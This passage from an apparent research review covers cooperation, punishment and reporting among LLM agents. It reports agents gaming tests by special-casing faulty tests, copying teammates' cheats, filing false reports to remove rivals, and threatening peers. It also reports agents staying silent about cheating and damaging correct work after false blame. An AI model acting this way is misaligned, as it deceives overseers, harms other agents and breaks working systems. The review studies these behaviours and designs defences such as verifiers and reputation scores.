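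The agents' written justifications help to explain the difference. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort them by type. Agents in increasingly cooperative groups appealed to the common good 63 percentage points more often than agents in groups that drifted towards defection. Agents in the defecting groups more often cited equilibrium strategies and the advantage of free-riding. One o1-mini agent, which had chosen the group without sanctions, noted that the group had no way to enforce cooperation and that others had been giving about 10 tokens, and concluded that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. Defecting agents also tended to say that they preferred the simpler group.

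The conventional models' success is weak evidence about the effect of punishment, because they hardly used it. GPT-4o gave almost no punishments, and GPT-4o-mini never free-rode even though it spent about 40% of its time in the group without sanctions. These models may contribute by default, as most of those in Huynh and colleagues' experiment seemed to. People in the 2006 experiment punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse. Rewards can deter free-riding if agents give them only to contributors, but rewarding has the same second-order problem as punishing, because an agent can collect rewards without giving any.

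Punishment can also reduce a group's earnings by more than it raises them. Each punishment token destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. High-effort o3-mini used more punishment relative to rewards than any other model, and its agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed.

### Do newer models do the same?

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on 2026 models. Researchers have run simpler versions in which agents cannot choose their group, and the results conflict.

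*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested open-weight models on one consumer graphics card, in games with four players and ten rounds. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, which is the usual ratio. The option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, in one case by more than half of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment, and did not change in two models that never punished. This correlation doesn't establish which came first, because falling contributions may also provoke punishment. The only reasoning-trained model completed too few runs of this game to compare.

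Teo found something similar in six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model family. With punishment, agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less in the final round. Three of the six sizes tended to punish high contributors more than low ones, which makes free-riding even more profitable. The largest model targeted low contributors. People who punish high contributors are often taking revenge on those who punished them, but Teo's agents were not, since the punishment an agent received hardly predicted how much it punished others in the next round. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

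In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with a newer and larger model. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in organisations of up to nine agents that all receive the same reward, and tested it at several points during training. In a public goods game without punishment, average contributions peaked at 81%, fell to 31% and ended near 50%. With a punishment stage, they stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. The threat of punishment alone may have been enough to keep contributions high, because agents that contribute nearly everything give one another little to punish.

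Avalon-M1 also reasons before it acts, so reasoning doesn't always undermine cooperation when free-riders face a penalty. But the original contrast is still untested on current models. Grok 4's behaviour in Zaman and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a model's type may matter less than its instructions.

### Talking, copying and voting

Agents may be able to cooperate without punishment if they can agree on what to do. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) compared communication with a training curriculum. The first test was a stag hunt, in which a player can catch a hare alone for a small, safe payoff or join a hunt for a stag, which pays more but fails if too few others take part. In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from zero to 96.7% when each agent could send one word before choosing. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same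 pattern, although o1-preview had cooperated poorly in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game.

One word is enough in a stag hunt because a player that expects the others to join has no reason to betray them. In a public goods game it has one, so a promise to contribute is less believable. Madmoun and Lahlou tested this in a four-player game with punishment:

| Multiplier | Communication | Share of tokens contributed | Average payoff |
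|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At a multiplier of 1.6, communication raised contributions but lowered payoffs by 31%. Every contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, so the extra contributions alone would have raised payoffs. The loss must have come from punishment, and Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that signalled an intention to cooperate became targets. An operator who measured only contributions would have missed this loss. At a multiplier of 4, communication worked perfectly, but free-riding gained nothing because each token a player put into the four-player pot returned one token to that player. The game had become a coordination problem, like the stag hunt.

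Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play a series of simpler games before the main one. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the agents' prompts. Agents given this full curriculum earned 153.6 tokens in the main game, compared with 211.7 for agents with no preparation. The early games were short prisoner's dilemmas that taught agents to betray one another, and the agents applied that lesson in a longer game where cooperation could have earned them more. When the researchers replaced the lessons with neutral advice, agents that had played the same games earned 251.1 tokens. Operators who let agents keep notes from past tasks could cause the same problem.

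*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studied agents fishing from a stock that regrows between rounds. Nobody told the agents how their catch would affect later payoffs. Each agent could give up some of its own payoff to punish a peer, see how well others were doing and vote on a common rule for fishing. The researchers varied the speed of regrowth, the model, and whether agents started with selfish or altruistic beliefs. A run ended when the stock collapsed or the first agent starved, so agents could fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

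Voting helped most. Groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average if they could neither vote nor learn from successful peers, 17.6 if they could only learn from peers, and 27.1 if they could only vote. Groups that started selfish lasted 38.2 rounds with voting alone. Learning from successful peers can backfire because the agent that overfishes looks the most successful until the stock runs out. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did best when fish regrew quickly, often reaching the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30 rounds.

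When Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation among simple rule-based agents collapsed faster. They did not run the same test on language models, which could punish in every condition.

### Eight mechanisms in one market

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared voluntary punishment with other ways of keeping order. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each needed unit it consumed, so it could profit only by trading. It could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen prompted every agent to maximise its own total and told it that it had no obligation to cooperate.

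The agents could always talk, and they remembered how each partner had behaved. Ng and Shen added one mechanism at a time and ran each market for 200 rounds. They introduced saboteurs programmed to cheat in every trade: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. The table shows the sum of the original agents' average earnings per round.

| Mechanism | First 50 rounds, no saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
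|---|---|---|
| A mediator carries out both sides of a trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and find new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| A central program warns, fines and suspends agents | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Paid complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 852 |
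| Voluntary punishment, 1 point to remove 3 | 189 | 685 |

Mediation did best because neither agent can cheat once both have handed a trade to the mediator, so nobody needs to be caught or punished. Agents used it for 58% of trades. Contracts offered similar protection in theory, but agents often rejected them or let them expire, and they broke 21% of those that came due.

Second-order free-riding, which Ng and Shen blame for the poor result of voluntary punishment, can't be the whole explanation. If every agent had left the punishing to others, the market should have done about as well as the one with communication only, but it earned 41% less in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteur arrived. Either the agents punished one another and destroyed value, or the possibility of anonymous punishment made them trade less. The experiment ran each mechanism only once, with one model, so the ranking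 of mechanisms with similar results could easily change. The gap between voluntary punishment and the leading mechanisms is large enough to take more seriously.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

A punisher also needs to know which conduct the group disapproves of. Before language-model agents became common, researchers studied this with reinforcement learning agents, which start with no knowledge of rules and learn from rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that could see every sanction in their group. Each agent learned to predict whether the group would approve of an action, and received an extra reward for punishing in line with that prediction. This reward addresses second-order free-riding by design, because it gives each agent its own incentive to punish. But the agents learn only what the group punishes, not whether the rule is useful, so chance events early on can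 lead to an arbitrary norm.

Arbitrary rules can help a group. In a study by Köster and colleagues, agents gathered berries, including a poisonous kind whose effects were delayed. Agents learned to avoid it more easily when others punished anyone who ate it. Adding a ban on a harmless berry improved the group's results further, because it gave agents more practice in enforcing and following rules.

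*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes agents that can learn norms without seeing any sanctions. Each agent assumes that the others mostly follow a shared set of rules and infers which rules would best explain their behaviour. If others repeatedly pass up apples on a neighbour's land, a rule against taking them becomes more likely. Learning this way took far less experience than learning from sanctions, and the rules survived as new agents replaced old ones. The agents complied because the researchers had given them an internal penalty for breaking rules they believed existed. The method would fail in a group where most agents deviate, since a newcomer would conclude that the rule doesn't exist.

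### Reporting a teammate

Reporting is easier for an agent than punishing, because someone else decides on the penalty and bears the burden of imposing it. Whether a model reports another agent without being asked seems to depend mostly on which model it is.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested agents on coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass them all. In 140 teams, a scripted teammate said in the team chat that it had written the expected answer into its code to pass the test. The three real agents in each team then wrote final reports to the user. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the teammate's cheating in 90% to 97% of its reports and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87%. Five models from other companies mentioned it in 0% to 20%.

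The silent models had different reasons for not reporting. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the teammate's message, so it had nothing to report. Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always read the chat but cheated on almost every task itself, and an agent that has cheated may avoid drawing attention to the practice. The two Claude models never cheated. Mentioning a teammate can also serve as an excuse. One DeepSeek agent told the user it was following "the team's established practice" and cited the teammate's message.

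Telling agents that a human auditor would read the chat made no reliable difference: 31% of reports mentioned the cheating, compared with 29% when agents were not told. Agents also rarely confronted the cheat. Agents in only 9 of the 140 teams posted anything in the chat, although two Claude Opus agents urged the teammate to tell its user. Teammates in the kitchen experiment were much quicker to name a culprit, but the sabotage there hindered them, whereas the scripted teammate's shortcut did not harm the others.

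Training agents as a team may make them less likely to report problems. Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1 in three scenarios at different stages of its training. In one, other agents pressed it to join a cyberattack that would earn credit for an unsolvable task. It never joined, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the evaluation team fell from 77% early in training to between 0% and 3% later. In another, agents could have taken control from a human committee. None did, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the danger fell from 100% to at most 7%.

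In the third scenario, a company wanted its engineers to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99% refused at every stage. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to about 37%, then recovered, ending at 53%. Zarov and colleagues suggest that training rewarded work inside the organisation and never rewarded contact with outsiders. They did not test this explanation, and the results come from one training run. They based the scenarios on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which no OpenAI agent alerted a human.

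An agent can stay silent about a peer's misconduct without lying or hiding evidence to protect it. The engineers' refusals suggest that a model may decline to help with a cover-up even when it doesn't report one. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that a well-behaved agent will report others.

### Peers or a central enforcer

The best argument for peer enforcement is that peers often know more than a monitor does. A tester notices careless code before any monitor sees a failed release, and a trading partner knows at once when goods do not arrive. Peer enforcement can also operate on an open network where nobody has authority over every agent, and it does not depend on a single enforcer that may fail or serve its owner's interests.

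A central enforcer avoids second-order free-riding if the platform automatically deducts a fee for it from every agent, since agents would free-ride on a voluntary fee. Full cooperation gives each of the four agents in the public goods game 32 tokens instead of 20, so each could pay 1 token a round and still gain 11. A central enforcer can also apply one standard to everyone and pass fines on to the victims, while peer punishment in these games destroys tokens and sometimes falls on the wrong agent. But the enforcer can act only on what it observes, and a badly chosen rule affects the whole group at once.

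The evidence so far favours a central enforcer where one is possible. In Ng and Shen's market, earnings were 7% higher with central penalties than with communication alone, and 43% lower with voluntary punishment. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' governance graph also sharply reduced collusion. Avalon-M1's near-full contributions are the main counterevidence.

Agents may do better to avoid cheats than to punish them when there is no central enforcer. An agent that drops a dishonest partner protects itself immediately, so it has a reason to act even if nobody else does. Letting agents choose new partners came second in Ng and Shen's market, ahead of central penalties. Avoiding cheats works less well in a team whose members cannot replace one another.

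The two approaches can be combined by having agents report what they see and a central program check the reports and set the penalties. Ng and Shen's complaints procedure worked this way and came second to last, partly because of how it awarded points. A victim lost 1 point for filing a complaint, gained 3 if it succeeded, and lost another 2 if it was invalid. With a net gain of 2 or a net loss of 3, the victim had to be at least 60% sure of winning for a complaint to be worthwhile. Agents seldom complained about the saboteurs, even though the adjudicator had a public record of every trade. An operator could return the point whenever the record confirms a complaint, which would make honest reports more rewarding while still penalizing false ones.

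## How is the power to accuse abused, and which designs withstand it?

Agents that can punish or report others can use that power against agents that have done nothing wrong. People sometimes punish even those who contribute most. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), 1,120 students in 16 cities played the four-player public goods game for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Players could spend tokens to punish one another at the usual rate of 1 token to remove 3, and they never learned who had punished them.

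Players in every city sometimes punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston, where contributions averaged 18 tokens with punishment available, and common in Athens, where they averaged 5.7. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Misdirected punishment also seems to lower contributions more than punishing free-riders raises them. Groups contributed about 0.5 tokens more for each extra point of average punishment aimed at free-riders, but 1.3 to 2.2 tokens less for each extra point aimed at people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

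Herrmann and colleagues think revenge explains much of the punishment of high contributors, but some players may simply have wanted to finish ahead. Paying 1 token to remove 3 gains a player 2 tokens on the target, whatever the target contributed. Revenge doesn't explain why some of Teo's models also punished high contributors, since two of the three model sizes that did so already showed the tendency in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. The tendency also changed with the wording, so Teo treats the finding as provisional.

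### Reporting rivals to remove them

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when competing agents can report one another to a platform. The penalty is removal, after which an agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. They built three simulated environments, each with written rules and up to 15 rounds:

- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product, and 64 simulated users each vote for their favourite post. The rules forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
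- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules forbid harmful, deceptive or inaccurate answers.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents take up to 100 fish each per round from a shared lake. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reporting, and the fishery closes if the stock collapses.

Half of the agents in each population were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a model, or training it further, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, fishing or reporting. The matching good agents were the same model fine-tuned on good advice and secure code.

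They made other bad agents with prompts of three strengths. The mildest told an agent to win at all costs, the next hinted that it could use the enforcement system to remove competitors, and the strongest told it directly to file reports to remove them. Even the mildest prompt was a poor test of ordinary ambition, because it also told the agent to ignore ethical considerations and predicted that its rivals would be "eliminated".

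The fine-tuned agents are more worrying because nobody had suggested this tactic to them. When the system removed every reported agent, they filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments, so it removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as rule-breakers. One agent reported a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also used private messages to threaten rivals or ask others to report them. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern of false reports with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

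The instructions may have contributed to the abuse in the chatbot environment. Early trials there produced few reports, so Ye and Steinhardt added a single reminder to think about climbing the leaderboard and about whether the last opponent deserved a report. The good agents received the same reminder, but a much smaller share of their reports were false.

### Why the fishery was different

In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by what each agent gains from removing a rival. The marketing agents compete for a fixed number of votes, so removing a competitor helps even if it broke no rule. Going from 16 agents to eight raises the average agent's share of the 64 votes from 4 to 8.

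In the fishery, it matters much more which agent is removed. The stock regrows by at most 225 fish a round, so 16 agents could sustainably take about 14 each. An agent that takes 100 uses up 44% of the regrowth, so removing it helps everyone else far more than removing an agent that takes 14. Even a selfish agent therefore has good reason to report the real offender.

This explains why accurate reports were attractive, but it doesn't fully explain why false ones were rare, since removing a restrained agent would still free 14 fish. Offenders were also easier to identify in the fishery, because every agent could see what the others had caught. A marketing agent has no such record for checking whether a rival's product claims are true.

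The agents with hostile prompts didn't make this distinction. They filed far more false reports in the fishery than the fine-tuned agents did, and when every report led to removal, most of the agents were gone within three rounds. So an operator can't rely on the structure of the environment to prevent false reports if some owners tell their agents to win at any cost.

### Five ways to handle a report

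Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. All rely on voluntary reports and use removal as the penalty, but they differ in what the platform does between a report and a removal.

Naive removes every reported agent. It needs no investigation, but it gives any agent the power to remove any other.

In Checked, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, verifies each report. It reads the rules, the reporter's stated reason and the accused agent's last three rounds of actions, and the platform removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation. This stops many invented accusations. But the platform has to run a check on every report, and an agent whose false report fails loses nothing and can try again in the next round.

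Backfire also removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. An agent can no longer keep filing false reports without penalty, but an honest reporter can be removed for one mistake, either its own or the verifier's. If the verifier rejected 5% of an honest agent's reports, the agent would have a 40% chance of removal by its tenth report.

RepVote gives each agent a reputation based on how many of its past reports the verifier accepted. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the verifier checks the accusation only when that score reaches 2/3. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. After one rejected report, its reputation falls to 1/2, and the verifier will not check its next accusation unless another agent supports it. Honest agents can recover from their mistakes, but agents that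 keep filing false reports gradually lose influence.

In RepVote, reputation affects whether an agent is checked, but not the verdict. This still protects innocent agents, because each check they avoid is one less chance for the verifier to make a mistake.

RepVote allows reputation laundering, in which an agent files enough valid reports to offset its false ones. EscRepVote tries to prevent this by making each false report count more than a valid one and more than the previous false one.

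### Three formulas for reputation

Let v be the number of an agent's reports that the verifier accepted and f the number it rejected. RepVote gives valid and false reports equal weight:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

The constants treat each new agent as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one, which gives the starting value of 2/3. Ye and Steinhardt also analyse a version that counts each false report three times:

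reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f)

In EscRepVote, the first false report counts three times, the second six times, the third nine times, and so on:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Suppose an agent has filed three valid reports and three false ones. Its reputation is 5/9, or 0.56, if valid and false reports count equally, and 5/15, or 0.33, if false reports count three times as much. If the weight escalates with each false report, the three false reports count as 3 + 6 + 9 = 18, and its reputation is 5/24, or 0.21.

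The gap widens as the agent files more reports. If half of its reports continue to be false, its reputation settles at 0.50 under the first formula and 0.25 under the second, but keeps falling towards zero under the third. To keep its reputation at or above 2/3, so that its report alone still triggers a check, an agent that files 100 reports can include at most 33 false ones under the first formula, 14 under the second and five under the third.

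Escalation has a similar effect on honest agents that make occasional mistakes. Suppose the verifier rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports. After 100 reports, EscRepVote gives it a reputation of 0.68, slightly above where it started. After 400 reports, its reputation is only 0.38, although it is as reliable as before, and the platform would need a second reporter before checking its accusations. Equal weights would give it a reputation of 0.95. This hardly matters in a run of 15 rounds, but it would on a platform where agents work for months. The platform could let old mistakes expire, though this would also help patient launderers.

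### How the mechanisms performed

A good mechanism removes many violators and few compliant agents. To compare the five mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt plot the share of violators removed by the end of each round against the share of compliant agents removed by then. They divide the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give over the same range, so a score of 1 is no better than chance.

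The score measures how well a mechanism chooses its targets, not how much misconduct it stops. Suppose a mechanism steadily removes agents until it has removed 60% of the violators and 20% of the compliant agents. The area under its curve is ½ × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the area for random removal is ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, so it scores 3. A mechanism that steadily removed agents but stopped at 3% of violators and 1% of compliant agents would also score 3.

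The table shows the scores, averaged over eight runs of each configuration.

| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | Told to win at all costs | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given a hint about abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
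| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot | Told to win at all costs | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot | Given a hint about abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
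| Fishery | Told to win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery | Given a hint about abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first in four of the 12 settings, second in seven and third in one. It never scored below 1.77, while every other mechanism, in at least one setting, did worse than chance or came much closer to it than EscRepVote ever did.

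Backfire had a higher average score than EscRepVote (3.03 vs. 2.76) and came first in five settings, all with prompts that hinted at abuse or ordered it. But its scores ranged from 6.83 against chatbot agents ordered to abuse reports to 0.72 against fine-tuned chatbot agents. A rejected report is strong evidence against the agent that filed it when bad agents constantly file false reports, but when abuse is less frequent, many rejected reports come from honest agents, and Backfire removes those agents too.

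In the marketing and chatbot environments, Checked did best against agents that were only instructed to win at all costs. Those agents filed relatively few false reports, so weighing the reporters' records was less useful. In the fishery, RepVote did best against the fine-tuned agents, with 7.65 compared to 4.47 for EscRepVote. The bad agents' reports there were mostly accurate, so a harsh penalty for errors may have silenced useful reporters.

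That difference could also be chance. In a separate test with four runs per configuration, Ye and Steinhardt varied how heavily EscRepVote counts false reports. In the same fishery setting, it scored 4.47 with a weight of 3, 8.93 with a weight of 5 and 5.33 with a weight of 7. They attribute such jumps to random variation between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. A weight of 1, which keeps the escalation but starts it lower, was never best, but it came close to a weight of 3 in several settings and beat it in one. The evidence for the exact penalty is therefore weaker than the evidence for keeping a record of each reporter.

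The checks also take computation. EscRepVote used less of the verifier's computation than Checked in eight of the 12 settings, ranging from 37% less to 71% more. Backfire used less than Checked in nine settings, but the range was wider, from 86% less to 97% more. A mechanism that keeps more honest agents in the system may also keep more reporters active, which could explain why filtering reports doesn't always reduce computation.

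An operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect has good reason to prefer EscRepVote, because its worst results are the least bad. Backfire would suit an operator confident that abuse is frequent and deliberate and that honest agents rarely make mistakes.

### Agents that did not know the rules

The experiment tested the mechanisms more as filters than as deterrents, because the instructions did not mention that Backfire could remove the reporter or that RepVote kept a record. They said only that a report might get its target banned. After each round, agents saw a list of removed agents, but not who had reported whom or which reports the verifier had accepted.

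Bad agents therefore had little chance to learn how to launder a reputation, which is the attack EscRepVote was designed to prevent. The mathematics shows that its formula resists an agent that mixes true and false reports at a steady rate, and the simulations show that it copes with agents that file false reports without knowing how the platform scores them. Neither covers an agent that reads the platform's published rules and plans around them.

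Telling agents about Backfire might make it work better, because some would stop filing false reports. But it might also stop honest agents from reporting anything they were unsure of, as seemed to happen with the complaints procedure in Ng and Shen's market.

Ye and Steinhardt also fixed each agent's type before the run started. A real agent might be honest for months and then change after it is updated, gets a new instruction from its owner or sees another agent cheat successfully.

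### Saving up a good record

A patient deviant agent can build up its reputation with valid reports before filing a false one. Under EscRepVote, an agent that has filed six valid reports can file one false report and still have a reputation of 2/3. To keep that reputation, it needs 18 valid reports for two false ones and 36 for three. This makes habitual false reporting harder to sustain, but the agent may need only one well-timed accusation against its main competitor.

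*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same weakness in groups that debate a question and give more weight to agents with a good record. Suppose three deviants have each earned a weight of 0.9 by answering honestly, while seven honest but less accurate agents have a weight of 0.35 each. If the deviants then agree on a wrong answer, they outvote the others by 2.7 to 2.45.

MiniRep evaluates each new answer as well as the agent's record. It compares the answers with one another, uses a small language model to assess whether each is correct, and checks for signs of manipulation, such as attempts to override instructions. It also limits the total influence of agents that run the same model. On competition mathematics problems, groups under attack were right 62.0% of the time with MiniRep and 54.4% with the best of seven alternatives, one of which scores agents much as RepVote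 does. MiniRep beat all seven in 84 of 112 attack conditions.

This supports combining a record with evidence about the case at hand, although Zhang and colleagues chose the attacks and designed MiniRep with those attacks in mind. MiniRep also requires information about which agents run the same model and, like EscRepVote, works only if each agent keeps one identity.

### Deceiving the verifier

In EscRepVote, even the most trusted reporter can only trigger a check, and the verifier decides who is removed. The verifier is Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model by current standards. Ye and Steinhardt chose it because a larger one would be too expensive at scale, and they acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could target it directly.

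An agent making a false report could mislead the verifier by giving a persuasive reason or hiding instructions in it, and the accused could do the same in its posts. If a false report succeeds, the platform removes an innocent agent and raises the reputation of the agent that lied. If a guilty agent fools the verifier, the honest agent that reported it loses reputation. Wrong verdicts therefore also make reporters' reputations less reliable.

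Ye and Steinhardt suggest using a cheap verifier as a filter and a more expensive one to make the final decision. An operator could also have a stronger model or a person recheck a random sample of verdicts, then correct the reputations that depended on the wrong ones. Suspending agents instead of removing them would make mistakes easier to reverse, but it would weaken the penalty for real violations.

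### Who counts as innocent?

The scores rely on another language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge which agents really broke the rules. Ye and Steinhardt compared its judgments with those of a stronger judge based on GPT-5.4. The two judges agreed on 89% of agents in the marketing environment, 81% in the chatbot environment and 82% in the fishery.

When the stronger judge disagreed with GPT-5-mini, it was usually because GPT-5-mini had missed a violation. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that their figures understate how often agents broke the rules. This also means that some of the reports they count as false were probably true. The stronger judge found violations by 13% of the agents GPT-5-mini had cleared in marketing, 28% in the chatbot environment and 37% in the fishery. A mechanism that removed one of those violators would lose points for a decision that may have been right.

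GPT-5-mini judged agents on both their private reasoning and their actions, whereas the verifier that handled reports saw only their actions. An agent that revealed a deceptive plan only in its reasoning could therefore count as a violator even though no report based on its public conduct could have proved it. Counting such agents is reasonable for studying intent, but it makes every mechanism look worse at catching violators than it would if only visible conduct counted.

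### When the accused believes the accusation

A false accusation can cause harm even if no platform acts on it, because the accused agent may try to fix a fault that doesn't exist. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested this with 365 tasks in which an agent's work was correct but someone blamed it for a later problem. The agent had records that supported its work but couldn't access the facts that would have settled the matter. The right response was to leave the work unchanged and ask for the missing evidence.

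In one case, a manager blamed a correct certificate setting for a website fault. The agent found that it had no replacement certificate and recognised that removing the setting would disable the site's secure connection. It removed the setting anyway and caused an outage.

Across 14 models, false accusations led agents to damage correct work in up to 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and act on it, while stronger ones often found the evidence that supported their work but damaged the work anyway. Agents were more likely to damage work they had just finished than work they had inherited with saved evidence.

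A deviant agent could exploit this without any formal power to punish. If it persuades an honest teammate to break something that worked, the teammate has a real fault in its record, and a verifier that looks only at recent actions may confirm the accusation. An agent's confession is weak evidence for the same reason, which is a problem for any platform that offers leniency to agents that confess.

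Mao and colleagues found that a simple rule about evidence reduced false confessions. A separate safeguard in the software around the agent cut the damage by 74%. That safeguard relied on signals from the benchmark, which an operator would have to replace with its own. An operator could also stop an accused agent from changing the disputed work until someone has checked the claim, which would preserve the work and the evidence.

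## Does catching one cheat stop the others?

A penalty can deter or remove the agent that broke a rule, but its teammates may already have seen what it did and copied it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how often this happens among programming agents. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each before running it. The experiments studied reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded.

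Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write special code for the tested inputs, and to write "ABORT" with an explanation if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. Agents cheated by making that test pass, for example by recognising its input and returning the wrong answer it expected.

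Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work.

Vaid reports 20,111 agents across six commercial models. That total counts an agent once for each round it worked, and 80% of the agents counted ran a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

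### From an empty record to an accepted cheat

When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams of 4 and 16 cheated. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68 when the record was empty.

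In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the record's effect, because agents working on problems that are easier to cheat on are more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one. Vaid therefore planted a real agent's cheat in the record and varied what else the agents saw. The table shows results for Luna from several experiments.

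| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem and the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| A cheat without a label | 64% |
| A cheat without a label, and an honest agent's warning | 21% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed this and penalized the author | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

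Most agents also copied a cheat that the automatic check had labelled "rejected". They cheated less when another model had reviewed the code. That reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record still cheated. If 15 teammates saw such a cheat and copied it at this rate, the operator could expect about five new cheats, compared with one if the 15 had worked alone.

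### Differences between models

Vaid repeated the main comparisons on other models. Every OpenAI model and two small open-weight models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. For three of them, Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

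Most of the increase came from the first cheat, so an operator who waits for a pattern may act too late. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

This doesn't show that one company's models are immune. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats from a teammate's code, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. That study used an older Claude model and a different kind of cheat, which disabled the tests instead of fitting the code to them. Operators should therefore test the models they use on the kinds of cheating their systems allow.

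### New tasks and larger networks

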